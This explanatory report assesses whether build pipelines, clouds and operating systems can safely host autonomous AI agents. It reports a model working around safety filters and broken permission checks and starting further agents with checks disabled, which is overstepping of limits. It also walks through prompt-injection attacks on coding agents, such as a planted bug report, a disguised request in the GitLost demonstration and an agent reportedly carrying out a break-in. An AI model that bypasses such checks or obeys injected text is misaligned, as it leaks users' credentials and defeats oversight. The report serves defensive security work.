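# Whether Mainstream Software Infrastructure Is Ready to Host Autonomous AI Agents

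## What an agent needs from the system that runs it

An AI agent is a program in which an AI model chooses and carries out a series of actions through software tools, with little or no human approval of each step. Companies use agents to write and test code, manage cloud services, fill in web forms and sort files. Much of this work happens on platforms that predate such agents: build services (which test and release software automatically), clouds (which rent out computers and storage), browsers and operating systems. Their designers expected each user to be either a person who logs in or a program whose behaviour its developer fixed in advance, and an agent is neither of these.

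### How an agent works

An agent is built around a large language model, which produces only text. A separate program, the harness, carries out the actions that text requests. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works*, which documents the company's coding agent, describes the harness as the layer that provides the model's tools and manages the text the model sees. A tool is any function the harness can run at the model's request, such as a shell command, a file edit or a web search.

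The model and the harness work in a loop. The harness first assembles a text containing the user's request and a description of each tool. The model responds with either a final answer or a structured request to use a tool. The harness checks a tool request against its permission rules, runs the tool and adds the result to the text. The model then receives the longer text and responds again. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists three ways the loop can end: the agent reaches the goal, the budget runs out, or the model refuses. In an example from ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, an agent asked to fix one bug follows a sequence of steps that nobody wrote beforehand: it reads several files, runs the tests, edits the code, runs the tests again, repairs a style error and tests once more.

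A platform can ask a human user for consent before a sensitive step, and an administrator can review what a fixed program does and grant it only the access it needs. A nightly backup job, for example, gets access to the disks it copies. Neither arrangement suits agents, because often no person is present to consent and the same agent may attempt very different actions from one run to the next. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a design for a new kind of operating system, describes a mismatch between what the user approves and the access the system grants. A user might ask an agent to organise a project's experimental results and write a summary, but on an ordinary operating system the agent's process can often also read other files, open network connections and start further programs.

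### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Whatever an agent reads joins the same text as its user's instructions. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker puts text in a web page, file or message, and the model wrongly treats it as an instruction. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening software to approve it. He compares prompt injection with SQL injection, an older flaw in which text from a web form could run as a database command. Engineers fixed that flaw with queries that keep commands and data apart. A language model has no such separation, because it only predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far. He therefore thinks it quite possible that no one will ever fully fix prompt injection.

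Security engineers call the result a confused deputy, meaning a program that someone else tricks into using its authority for them. The term comes from a 1988 paper by N. Hardy, and *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) applies it to the frameworks on which developers build agents. Engineers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but a language model is, in David C's phrase, "inherently confusable", and system designers can only make such tricks less likely and less damaging. The attacker doesn't need to steal a password, because the agent already has access. A sandbox limits what the code inside it can read, change or contact, but *Kairos* (2026), a proposal for a security monitor, explains that this isolation doesn't control what the agent does with the access it has.

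Better models have made attacks harder, but a cloud or a build service still needs these protections because it hosts agents from many makers and cannot plan around the most resistant one. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 includes a test by the security firm Gray Swan with 1,804 known attacks. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 1.0% chance of success against Fable 5.1. For most models from other companies, the chance was between 24% and 53%, and for the most resistant of them it was 9.2%.

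Known attacks are also easier to resist than an attacker that adapts to its target. Gray Swan built an adaptive attacker, trained it on 40 coding scenarios and gave it 200 attempts at each. It succeeded at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios, and in 36 when Anthropic switched on extra detectors for injected text. Anthropic considers this test much more generous to the attacker than real conditions, which seems fair, since real attackers rarely get to practise on the exact system they will face. No attack succeeded on the 2,826 requests that the newer model, Fable 5.1, answered itself. Every success came through an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, to which a safety filter had rerouted about 64% of the requests. The product a customer would have used included this rerouting, so it was still vulnerable.

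The best results come from models protected by additional software. In Anthropic's browser tests, attackers succeeded in 10 of 110 scenarios, but in none once the company turned on both its detectors and a filter that blocks dangerous actions. These safeguards are part of Anthropic's own products, so a platform cannot assume that every agent it hosts will come with similar ones.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives a reason why training may never close the gap. Suppose an email asks for a travel refund and adds that the department head has approved it. The agent should act if the approval is real, but the email is an attack if the sender invented it, and the agent has no evidence to tell which is true. A rule that rejects all such claims would block honest requests, while one that accepts them would let attacks through. The argument is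 informal, but the paper backs it with experiments. One used 4,200 pairs of business emails that differed in a single clause, which in one version claimed an authority the user had never granted. Two widely available injection detectors told the versions apart about as well as guessing. In another experiment, an automated attacker that kept adjusting the claimed circumstances succeeded 96.7% of the time against an email assistant that had resisted more than 99% of fixed attacks.

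The same argument applies to any fixed rule that a platform might impose. A platform cannot judge whether a refund is proper either, but it can limit the damage from a wrong judgement. David C recommends safeguards that do not depend on a language model. He also passes on a principle from a discussion between the programmers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's level. Under this strict principle, an agent that has read a stranger's bug report could do no more to the project than the stranger could, which rules out a good deal of useful work.

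### The controls a platform has to supply

An egress policy specifies which outside destinations a workload (any job running on the platform) may contact, and how. The simplest kind is a list of permitted internet domains. In the AgenticOS design, each task would also declare the paths it needs within a domain, the types of request it will send, their rate and the kind of data involved.

A per-task identity is an identity or credential that the platform issues for one task, limits to what that task needs, and ends when the task ends. Organisations mostly improvise instead, and Kalyanasundaram's *Identity and Access Management for AI Agents* describes the common substitutes. An agent may borrow the session of the person who launched it, along with all of that person's permissions. Or it may use a service account, a software identity that typically has no owner and no expiry date. Workload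 identity, which running software proves with short-lived tokens or certificates instead of a stored password, is a better starting point. By itself, it identifies the calling service to the receiving system but provides little information about the person or the consent behind the call.

Action provenance is a trustworthy record that links an action to the agent, the task and the person behind it. An ordinary access log records only which credential made the request. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026), in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, reviewed 89 sources and set three conditions for a consequential action: someone can trace it to a human, it stays within what that human delegated, and people can contest it afterwards. They found few documented deployments that reliably meet all three. When one agent hands work to another, the record has to remain intact.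 *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) would require cryptographic evidence at every step that the authority began with a human grant.

A platform also needs a way to stop an agent. The user of a coding agent can usually interrupt it, but that depends on the harness and on someone watching. Ending the agent's process may leave other things in place, such as a second agent it started, a queued job or a token that still works. Kalyanasundaram therefore proposes that withdrawing an agent's identity should also remove the identities and permissions it had passed on.

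Undoing an agent's actions is harder, because some of them have effects outside the platform. Version control can restore an edited file, but nothing can recall a sent email or a password that someone has already copied. Willison (2026) discussed a test in which 6,000 prompt injection attempts failed, but still advised against any deployment where a successful attempt could cause irreversible damage.

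Finally, a platform needs enough capacity to carry an agent's traffic and a way to cap it, because an agent can repeat a loop quickly and for a long time. Dehghantanha lists deliberate waste as one aim of attackers, who can push an agent into endless loops to exhaust a quota or run up a bill. A badly framed task could have much the same effect without an attacker.

### A failing test, step by step

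Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing test in a public software project. The agent runs on a rented Linux machine under the developer's account and has the developer's access token for the code-hosting site. The harness approves commands automatically. The platform has no agent-specific controls and doesn't restrict outbound network connections. To understand the failure, the agent reads a stranger's public bug report (an issue). It then runs the project's code, installs a package and opens a pull request, which proposes a change to the project.

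| Step | Credential in use | Destinations within reach | Log entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the issue | The developer's access token | The whole internet | At most, a read request under the developer's name |
| Runs the code and its tests | The developer's account on the machine, with every file and key it can open | The whole internet, for the agent and for the code under test | Terminal output; a record of each process only if an administrator turned that on |
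| Installs a package | None for a public package registry; any installation script runs under the developer's account | The whole internet, including addresses that the package's author chose | A download from the machine's address, and a changed list of dependencies |
| Opens the pull request | The same access token, now for writing | The whole internet | A pull request under the developer's name, with a time |

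Now suppose the stranger writes in the issue that anyone reproducing the bug should first install a small helper package. Genuine bug reports contain such requests too, but the stranger wrote this package, and its installation script copies the access token to the stranger's server. The agent never exceeds its permissions. An investigator later finds log entries for a download, a changed file and a pull request. Those entries don't show which decisions were the developer's and which were the agent's, or that the idea of installing the package came from the issue.

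Researchers demonstrated a similar attack in May 2025. Kalyanasundaram recounts how a malicious issue on GitHub, the code-hosting site, hijacked an AI assistant and made it leak data from the user's private repositories. He argues that narrow, single-purpose tokens would have limited the damage even though the injection worked.

In the invented case, an egress policy that allows connections only to the code host and the package registry would block the copy to the stranger's server. The agent could still paste the token into the pull request, because the policy has to allow the code host. A credential that covers one branch of one repository and expires with the task would be of little use to the thief. A provenance record would show the developer what the agent had done with its delegated authority and when to stop trusting it. Closing the pull request would undo the proposed change, but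 the developer would still have to cancel the leaked token. If the script had run on a machine inside a build pipeline, it might also have found the keys the project uses to publish its software.

### Five questions for each control

A control may exist only in a research design such as AgenticOS, which shows what a platform could do but which a customer cannot switch on. If a vendor does offer the control, it may still be in public preview, a trial stage that often comes before general availability, when the vendor supports the feature for production use. A company may reasonably refuse to rely on a preview for its security.

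A control should be on by default, because many customers never change a default and some will not know that the control exists. Defaults can be slow to improve. By David C's account, database injection attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites already used databases, and it took a decade of compromises and data leaks to bring better defaults.

Limits on an agent should be enforced where the agent cannot change them. An agent that runs arbitrary code may be able to edit a configuration file or start a program that ignores the harness's rules. A firewall outside its machine is much harder to tamper with, provided that the agent has no credential for managing it. Agents may bypass controls even when no attacker is involved. When Anthropic monitored use by its own staff, it found rare cases in which Claude Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, worked around safety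 filters or broken permission checks. In very rare cases, it started further agents with those checks disabled. All these cases made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs, and each time the model was trying to finish the user's task. *Kairos* accordingly places its monitor outside the agent's reach and requires no cooperation from the agent.

The system should be able to limit an agent's access to what a single task needs. A company-wide network rule has to allow every destination that any of the company's work requires, so an agent fixing a test could contact the payroll provider. A credential that the agent keeps from one job to the next, or a separate Windows agent account shared by every task, can also give it access that the current task doesn't need.

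## Who can start a build pipeline and which secrets it receives

A build pipeline (CI/CD, for continuous integration and delivery) often holds the keys a project uses to publish its software, so anyone who gets code to run there may be able to publish in the project's name. GitHub Actions is among the most widely used pipeline services. Houwing (2026) traced its history in *Keep the creepy crawlies out of you workflows*. GitHub introduced the service in 2018, before coding agents existed, and chose many of the early defaults for ease of use. It ran about 23 million jobs a day in early 2024 and later reached 71 million.

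### From the event to the secrets

*Attacking and Defending GitHub Actions* (Gerst, 2026) lists the events that can start a run: someone pushes new code, opens a pull request or starts the run by hand, or another workflow starts it. GitHub then reads a workflow file, which lists the commands to run and sits in a fixed folder of the repository (the project's code and its history).

By default, everyone with write access to a repository can start its workflows, as GitHub (2026) explained when it released a control for this. GitHub also normally uses the version of the workflow file in the commit, or saved change, that triggered the run, so anyone who can change the code can also change what the pipeline does. A coding agent usually needs write access to do its work, so by default it can also run the pipeline.

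In May 2026, attackers used this route in the Megalodon campaign, pushing their own workflow files into more than 5,500 repositories in under six hours and collecting cloud keys from the resulting runs. These figures come from *The Missing Authorization Layer in GitHub Actions*, a post by Keycard, which has a product to sell.

Outsiders without write access can also trigger some workflows by opening a pull request from a fork, their own copy of the repository. Ordinarily, the workflow then runs without secrets and with a read-only token. These limits protect the project, but they also prevent the workflow from labeling or commenting on the pull request. In 2020, GitHub added a second trigger, `pull_request_target`, which runs the project's own workflow with access to its secrets and a token that can write. This is reasonably safe unless the workflow runs code from the fork or inserts a stranger's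 text into a command.

In some projects, a stranger can start a build pipeline by commenting on a pull request. In April 2026, someone with a two-day-old GitHub account commented on an old pull request in elementary-data, a Python project. One of the project's workflows copied the comment into a shell command, and the text ran as code. Within ten minutes, the attacker had published a version of the package that stole credentials. *GitHub Actions is the weakest link*, an essay on recent attacks, notes that no maintainer had to click anything.

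Once GitHub accepts an event, it assigns each job to a runner, the machine that executes it. The job receives a token for accessing GitHub. The *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a software security non-profit, describes this token as short-lived and limited to one repository. The token originally allowed a job to change almost everything in that repository. In February 2023, GitHub made it read-only by default for new repositories and organisations, but owners of older ones had to opt in.

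The job may also receive secrets, which are the passwords, keys and tokens it uses to reach other systems. Many of these remain valid long after the job ends. GitHub lets owners store secrets for a whole repository or organisation, and a workflow refers to them by name. Some workflows call a shared, reusable workflow and pass it every repository secret with a single setting, a practice that Sonar, a maker of code-checking tools, advises against. Teams can narrow this access with environment secrets, which GitHub ties to a deployment stage such as production. However, any code running in a job can generally read the secrets that job receives.

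Much of that code comes from actions, which are ready-made workflow steps written by other people. GitHub's marketplace lists more than 30,000 of them. Workflows usually refer to an action by a tag, a label such as `v1` that the action's owner can move to different code, and GitHub looks up the tag again on every run. Whoever controls a popular action can therefore change what runs in thousands of other projects without editing their files.

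A developer can instead pin an action, which means naming one exact commit by its long identifying code. *GitHub Actions is the weakest link* (2026) examined packages on PyPI, the main registry for Python software, and found that 91% of those using third-party actions refer to at least one by a movable tag. Even a pinned commit may not come from the original project, because GitHub keeps a project and its forks in one shared store and lets a commit that exists only in a stranger's fork be referenced under the original project's name.

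### Three attacks and the part AI played in them

The attackers who compromised tj-actions/changed-files in March 2025 exploited several of these weaknesses in turn. The action is a small tool that lists which files a change modifies.

1. In November 2024, an attacker sent a malicious pull request to a project called spotbugs. A `pull_request_target` workflow there built the attacker's code, which took a maintainer's personal access token.
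2. The same token gave access to another project, reviewdog. On 11 March 2025, the attacker added malicious code to one of reviewdog's actions and moved its `v1` tag to that code.
3. The tj-actions project depended on this action by tag. Houwing considers it most likely that the malicious code exposed the access token of the tj-actions bot, an automated account.
4. On 14 and 15 March, tags for changed-files led to a malicious commit that belonged to no branch of the project. About 23,000 repositories referred to the action by tag.
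5. The malicious code searched the runner's memory for secrets and printed them in the build log, which anyone can read if the repository is public.

The dates are from Heidi (2026), in *Securing CI/CD with Chainguard*, and most of the other details are from *GitHub Actions is the weakest link*. Both describe all 23,000 repositories as affected, but the number that leaked a secret was probably smaller, because a repository was exposed only if it ran the action while the tag was altered. The original target was the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Neither source mentions any AI tool.

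AI played a part in the late August 2025 attack on Nx, a build tool, but only after the break-in. A workflow pasted the title of each pull request into a shell command, so the attacker wrote a title that ran as code and obtained the token for publishing Nx on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. The malicious releases then searched developers' machines for the credentials of AI coding assistants and used them to find and copy private repositories. More than 5,000 private repositories became public for a short time. The assistants' credentials evidently gave access to much more than their owners intended to use them for.

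The attack on Trivy, a security scanner made by the company Aqua, also began with a `pull_request_target` workflow, in late February 2026. Aqua cleaned up but did not replace all its credentials at once. Three weeks later, an attacker used tokens from the first theft to point 76 of the 77 version tags on Trivy's action to malicious code. This affected even users who had deliberately stayed on an old version, because they had selected it by tag. StepSecurity, a security company, and others attributed the February break-in to hackerbot-claw, which described itself as an autonomous security research agent running on a Claude model. If that description is accurate, an AI agent carried out the break-in.

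A better model inside the pipeline would not have prevented any of the three attacks. Each attacker used features that worked as GitHub had documented them. Such weaknesses are common: *Case for GitHub Actions security*, from the monitoring company Datadog's Security Labs, reported at least one vulnerable workflow or action at two out of three organisations.

### GitHub's roadmap and what followed

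In March 2026, a year after the tj-actions attack, GitHub published a security roadmap that cited all three incidents. It gave target dates as a number of months from publication. The plan also included the Actions Data Stream, a live feed of pipeline activity, and an egress firewall for GitHub's runners.

| Control | Target in the roadmap | State in early December 2026 | On by default |
|---|---|---|---|
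| Execution protections: rules on who and what may start a workflow | Public preview in 3–6 months, general availability in 6 | Preview on 18 June, general availability on 17 September | No, apart from the rule in the next row |
| Block on `pull_request_target` | Only as a rule that administrators could choose | Due to take effect on 2 December | Yes, in public repositories |
| Lockfiles: a record of the exact code behind each action | Public preview in 3–6 months, general availability in 6 | Preview on 14 October, general availability on 28 October | No |
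| Scoped secrets: secrets tied to a branch, environment or workflow | Public preview in 3–6 months, general availability in 6 | No release announced | Not applicable |
| Removal of secret management from ordinary write access | General availability in 3–6 months | No release announced | Not applicable |

GitHub released execution protections on time. Before a run starts, GitHub checks it against an administrator's list of permitted actors and events. An actor can be a named user, everyone with a certain role, or an automated account such as Copilot, GitHub's AI assistant. *GitHub Separates Who Writes Code From Who Runs Your CI* (Smith, 2026) describes what GitHub added for general availability. The most useful addition is a rule for a single workflow file, which lets a company restrict its release workflow to a few people while every contributor can still run the tests.

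With these rules, a company can allow Copilot to write code but not to start a pipeline. Other agents are harder to identify. If an agent uses a developer's access token, as in the failing-test example, GitHub treats its actions as the developer's, so a rule that admits the developer presumably also admits the agent.

The default block on `pull_request_target` goes further than the roadmap did. GitHub first announced it for 2 November 2026, then postponed it to 2 December (*pull_request_target blocked by default December 2*, 2026). It scheduled two-hour trial blocks on 9 and 16 November so that owners could find out which of their workflows would fail. Owners can still allow the trigger explicitly. The block doesn't apply to private or internal repositories, or to GitHub Enterprise Server, the edition that companies run on their own machines.

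GitHub had resisted such changes because they break existing workflows. *GitHub Actions is the weakest link*, published in April, argued that the changes should break those workflows because they kept going wrong, and that optional controls would mainly be used by projects already paying attention to security. GitHub has partly moved towards this view. InfoQ's *GitHub Hardens npm and Actions Defaults, Drawing Debate over Delays versus Signing* (2026) noted that many of the changes between March and July altered defaults rather than just adding options.

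Two of those changes, both from June, block methods that attackers had used. GitHub's official checkout action, which downloads a project's code to the runner, now rejects code from forks in workflows started by the commonly exploited triggers. GitHub also stopped less trusted workflows from altering the cache, a store of files that later jobs reuse. In December 2024, attackers had planted code in the cache of Ultralytics, a computer vision project. Its release workflow later restored the cache and published two versions containing cryptocurrency-mining software.

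Pinning an action to an exact commit keeps out an attacker's changes, but it also delays the maintainer's fixes. TechRepublic's *GitHub Automatically Holds Suspicious Actions Runs, but Repository Owners Must Approve Them* explained that workflows referring to a supported major version by tag received the new checkout default automatically, while those pinned to an exact commit needed an update.

Lockfiles make pinning easier to manage. A developer runs a tool that records the exact commit behind each action in a workflow, including actions that other actions use. GitHub then runs those commits even if someone moves a tag, and its update bot, Dependabot, keeps the record current. A project that had locked its workflows beforehand would have been safe from the moved tags in the tj-actions and Trivy attacks. According to GitHub's release note (2026), a lockfile does not show whether the locked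 code is safe, so a developer who locks a malicious version will keep running it.

GitHub released lockfiles about a month after its target date, and the preview lasted only two weeks. Roughly three years earlier, it had closed a request for them as not planned. Each project has to adopt them itself, although an administrator can make them compulsory. Administrators could already require pinned actions, but the Eclipse Foundation's *Stop trusting mutable references* pointed out that this rule did not cover reusable workflows, which projects could still call by tag.

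### The missing control over secrets

Scoped secrets would address the weakness that did the most damage in these attacks. Under the roadmap, an owner could restrict a secret to one branch, environment or workflow, and GitHub would withhold it from a modified workflow. A reusable workflow would no longer inherit its caller's secrets. Write access would no longer include the right to manage secrets, which would pass to administrators and a dedicated role.

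The target dates for all of this had passed by the end of September 2026. GitHub's list of Actions releases up to that month includes neither scoped secrets nor the change to write access, and neither appears to have shipped since. One part was available before the roadmap, as organisations have been able to create custom roles with the specific right to manage secrets since June 2025 (GitHub, 2025). A company can use these roles to give the right to a chosen person, but they don't take it away from everyone else with write access.

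To catch theft, GitHub now holds suspicious workflow runs in public repositories until an owner approves them. *Private repos still leak secrets to Gheist, a stolen GitHub token campaign* (Zorz, 2026) reports that in October 2026 a campaign called Gheist used stolen GitHub tokens to take secrets from private repositories, where this hold does not apply. Protections limited to public repositories make sense against anonymous strangers, who cannot reach private ones, but they do little against someone with a valid token, which an agent working inside a company also has.

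On 9 November 2026, GitHub (2026) began a public preview that scans build logs for leaked secrets, 20 months after the tj-actions attacker used logs to collect them. The scan starts after a run finishes, so an attacker may already have read the log in a public repository, but the owner still learns which secret to revoke.

Projects can also keep fewer secrets in the pipeline. With trusted publishing, a package registry accepts short-lived proof that a particular workflow is asking to publish, so the project no longer stores a permanent key. PyPI, npm and two other large registries support it. This form of workload identity is a clear improvement, but it also makes the workflow more valuable to an attacker, since anyone who hijacks a workflow authorized to publish can publish through it.

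### GitLab and other services

GitLab, a rival code host with its own CI/CD service, handles code from outside contributors more cautiously than GitHub. A proposed change from a fork normally runs its pipeline in the fork, with the fork's secrets rather than the parent project's. GitLab also lets a project mark a secret as protected, so that only pipelines on protected branches and tags receive it. This provides part of what GitHub plans to offer with scoped secrets. But GitLab pipelines can still include shared configuration by branch or tag, so what they run can change if someone moves that branch or tag to a different commit.

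For trusted publishing, PyPI and other registries accept identities from GitHub, GitLab and Google Cloud Build, and npm added support for the CI/CD service CircleCI in April 2026. But most packages that use trusted publishing come from GitHub's own runners, according to *GitHub Actions is the weakest link*. A weak default at GitHub therefore affects far more published software than one at its competitors.

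### How well the controls fit an agent

Execution protections come closest to what an agent requires. They are generally available, and GitHub checks them before the runner starts, so code inside the job cannot turn them off. An agent would need an administrator's credential to change them. Their main shortcoming is that a company has to write most of the rules itself. Smith also reports that only the Enterprise Cloud plan includes evaluate mode, which shows what a rule would block without enforcing it, so companies on other plans will find it harder to test rules first.

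A lockfile is easier for an agent to change because it is stored in the repository. An agent with write access could add a new action and update the lockfile in the same pull request. A human would notice both changes only if the project requires review and the reviewer knows what to look for. The setting that narrows the job token's permissions has the same weakness because it is in a workflow file, which is also stored in the repository.

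The job token is the nearest thing GitHub Actions has to a per-task identity. It lasts about as long as the job, and a developer can limit its permissions. But the developer sets those limits for the workflow, not for each request the agent works on. If a workflow lets an agent edit files, the token allows the same edits whether someone asked for a spelling correction or a new login system.

Stored secrets are even less suited to single tasks. An agent correcting a spelling mistake could read a publishing key if its job received one for another purpose. Until scoped secrets are available, the practical remedy is to run the agent in a job without such secrets and publish from a separate job. GitHub Agentic Workflows, generally available since October 2026, similarly gives the agent read-only access and leaves changes to separate jobs (InfoQ, *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally Available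 with Isolation and Budget Controls*, 2026).

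## Running a coding agent inside a pipeline

The simplest way to put a coding agent in a pipeline is to add it as a step in a workflow file. Maintainers use these steps to label new issues, review pull requests, find out why a build failed and draft release notes. Most of this work requires the agent to read what other people have written, and in a public project anyone with a GitHub account can open an issue or leave a comment.

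In the attacks on elementary-data and Nx, a stranger's text ran as code in a shell command. Developers can prevent this by putting the text in a variable, which the shell treats as data. Daelman explains in *PromptPwnd* that a variable does not protect against prompt injection, because the model still reads the text.

*Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways an injected instruction can do harm. In a prompt-to-agent attack, the instruction changes what the agent does with its own tools. In a prompt-to-script attack, it changes the agent's answer, and a later step acts on that answer. Taking away the agent's tools is therefore not enough if later steps trust its output. The paper illustrates both attacks with a workflow from the public repository of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The workflow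 gave the agent the title and text of each new issue and asked it to choose labels, and a second job applied whatever labels it returned. A wrong label is a small problem, but the same arrangement could be serious if the second job deployed software.

### Published attacks and the vendors' fixes

Daelman's employer, the security company Aikido, published the first widely reported findings in December 2025. They concerned Google's Gemini CLI, Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's AI Inference, all of which developers can run as pipeline steps. Aikido, which sells a scanner for such flaws, counted at least five Fortune 500 companies with affected workflows, though it had confirmed a working attack in only some of the cases it found.

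The most detailed case was Google's repository for Gemini CLI, where a workflow used a Gemini model to sort new issues. The agent had access to a key for the Gemini service, a Google Cloud token and a GitHub token that could change issues and pull requests. It could run only a handful of commands, mostly for viewing and editing issues, but these were enough to leak a key by writing it into a public issue. Aikido demonstrated this on a private copy with test credentials, and Google fixed the workflow within four days.

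Claude Code and Codex had safer defaults. Their pipeline actions run only if the person who triggered the workflow has write access to the repository. A maintainer can switch this check off, and has a reason to if the agent is meant to help with issues filed by strangers. With the check off in Claude Code's action, Aikido could almost always obtain a privileged GitHub token. The attack worked even when the workflow did not paste the stranger's text into the prompt, because Claude fetched the text with its own tools. By default, Codex also removes administrator rights on the runner, so a maintainer would have to weaken both settings before an attack worked.

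eSecurity Planet's *Black Hat 2026* reports that the security company Novee found critical flaws in the coding agents of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which it presented at the Black Hat conference in August 2026. Novee found the flaws in the vendors' own repositories and with default configurations. A stranger could steal credentials or run code in the workflow by opening a single issue. All three companies released mitigations.

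An agent can also endanger a release even when its own job holds no publishing key. Wang and colleagues describe Clinejection, an attack that the security company Snyk had analysed. It combined prompt injection through an issue with cache poisoning, which had been used earlier against Ultralytics, to compromise a project's release workflow and make unauthorized publishing possible.

To find out how common such flaws are, Wang and colleagues built a tool that tracks text from a GitHub event into an agent's prompt, and from the agent's answer into later commands. They ran it on 13,392 workflows in 10,792 repositories. The tool flagged 519 possible vulnerabilities, of which the researchers confirmed 496 as exploitable, or about one for every 27 workflows. Of these, 343 were previously unknown. The researchers prioritized reporting 187 and received 26 replies from maintainers, who accepted or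 fixed 24. The 496 include cases where an attacker could change only a label or a comment, so that total overstates the number of projects that could lose a credential.

The same study examined 1,033 actions that their makers or the researchers' searches had linked to AI. Only 21 had an explicit setting for who may call them. That figure probably overstates the problem, because 301 of the actions did not use a language model. The researchers also looked mainly at each action's published settings, so they could have missed a check inside its code.

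### How GitHub Agentic Workflows divides the work

In an ordinary Actions job, all programs share what GitHub's *Under the hood* calls a single trust domain, so an agent there can read credentials in the job's variables and files, interfere with other tools and contact any server. GitHub considers this setup useful for fixed automation but unsafe for an agent that reads untrusted text, so it built Agentic Workflows assuming that an agent will try to misuse whatever it can reach. The product entered technical preview in February 2026 and public preview in June. It became generally available on 28 October for the Free, Team and Enterprise plans (Rojas, 2026, *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*).

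The author of an agentic workflow writes one file with two parts. The first part contains settings, including the event that starts the workflow, the domains the agent may contact and the kinds of change it may propose. The second contains instructions in plain English. A compiler turns the file into an ordinary Actions workflow and pins the actions it uses to exact commits. In strict mode, which is the default, it rejects any file that gives the agent write permission. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes what happens once an event arrives:

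1. A first job checks the role of whoever triggered the run. If that person lacks the required role, GitHub skips all the other jobs.
2. A second job cleans the text of the issue or comment that started the run. It disables mentions of other users, neutralises HTML tags, removes links to unapproved sites and shortens very long text. An instruction in plain English passes through.
3. The agent starts in a container, which isolates it from the rest of the runner, and has read-only permissions on GitHub. A firewall blocks its web traffic except to the domains on the author's list.
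4. A gateway in a separate container connects the agent to its tools and holds their credentials. The agent can use only the tools that the author listed. In public repositories, the gateway also hides content from anyone who is not an owner, member or collaborator, a safeguard that GitHub calls integrity filtering.
5. A proxy in another container adds the secret key to each request the agent sends to its AI model, so the agent never holds the key.
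6. The agent writes its proposed changes to a file, because it cannot make them itself. Before the file leaves the job, the system searches it for the workflow's secrets and masks them.
7. A detection job, also without write permission, gives the proposals to a second AI agent, which looks for leaked secrets and malicious code. If it finds any, the run ends there.
8. Separate jobs then carry out the changes. Each has only the write permissions that its kind of change requires, and the author can limit the number of changes, for example to three pull requests per run.

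Most of these safeguards would still work if an attacker had complete control of the model, as David C of the National Cyber Security Centre recommends. The detection job is the exception because it normally uses the same AI engine as the agent and reads material that the attacker may have influenced, so one well-written injection might deceive both. Workflow authors can add conventional scanners to this job and can also require a person to approve the changes before the write jobs run. GitHub enforces that approval outside the workflow, where the agent cannot alter it.

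The firewall, the gateway and the proxy run on the same virtual machine as the agent, so they protect the run only as long as the agent cannot break out of its container. The October release added an option to run the agent in a micro-VM, a small virtual machine of its own. The container also only partly isolates the agent from the runner. Many coding agents fail without the compilers and other programs on the runner, so GitHub gives them a restricted view of the runner's files.

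The proxy keeps the model key secret, but GitHub cautions that it does not reliably distinguish the agent from other code in the same container. A malicious test could presumably send its own requests to the model at the project's expense. GitHub's documentation describes a default limit of $10 per run, which should contain the cost.

### The failing test in a pipeline

Suppose the developer from the earlier example now starts the agent by hand in a pipeline and asks it to fix the failing test. The stranger's issue still asks for a small helper package whose installation script steals credentials. The table compares an agent that runs as an ordinary Actions step with one in Agentic Workflows under default settings. In both cases, the workflow's author has allowed pull requests and access to the package registry.

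| Step | Ordinary Actions step | Agentic Workflows |
|---|---|---|
| The developer starts the run | A check on the developer's role depends on the action; those for Claude Code and Codex have one by default | The first job checks the developer's role |
| The agent reads the issue | The model receives the full text | In a public repository, the gateway hides the issue because a stranger wrote it |
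| The agent installs the package | The script can read the job's secrets and send them to any server | The script runs in a container without the project's stored secrets and can contact only listed domains |
| The agent opens the pull request | It uses a token that can write to the repository | It submits a proposal, which one job checks and another turns into a pull request |

Hiding the issue stops the attack, but it also hides the bug report. A trusted reviewer can let the issue through by adding a label, and a developer who wants the bug fixed will probably do so. The agent may then follow the stranger's advice and install the package. This time the script finds no token that can write to the repository, and the firewall blocks the connection to the stranger's server.

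The agent's proposal may still add the malicious package to the project's dependencies, where the detection job or a human reviewer could notice it. If neither does, the project's ordinary tests will install the package again when they run on the pull request, this time on a normal runner outside the agent's firewall and with whatever secrets that job receives. Agentic Workflows protects only the run in which the agent works, so the project also needs to treat the resulting pull request like one from a stranger.

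### Protections that depend on the author

The safeguards on the agent's writes apply only to changes that go through the proposal system. A workflow's author can instead give the agent direct write permission or add custom jobs. GitHub's FAQ describes both as separate trust boundaries that do not inherit all the protections. InfoQ reported at general availability that the protections depend on how each team configures its workflow. GitHub's *Security Best Practices* recommends strict mode for production, but strict mode is a setting in a file the author controls.

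Authors can also weaken other safeguards by passing a secret to the agent, adding permitted domains or turning off the sandbox. Sometimes the task requires this. A workflow that sorts bug reports or detects spam has to read what strangers write, so its author must disable the integrity filter, even though an injection is most likely in such a workflow.

In July 2026, while Agentic Workflows was in public preview, the security company Noma published a demonstration called GitLost, which showed how a poorly configured workflow can leak private data. SiliconANGLE's *‘GitLost’ vulnerability let GitHub’s AI workflows leak private repositories* (2026) reports that Noma tested a workflow that answered new issues in a public repository and could also read the organisation's private repositories. Noma posted an issue disguised as a sales executive's request for the contents of files elsewhere in the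 organisation. The agent fetched a file from a private repository and posted it in a public comment.

The agent stayed within its permissions, since the author had allowed it to read private repositories and post comments. The role check probably didn't help either, because the run started when GitHub's automation assigned the issue to someone, not when the stranger wrote it. GitHub had safeguards against this kind of leak, but Noma got past them with a small change of wording, so at least one safeguard seems to have relied on a model's judgement.

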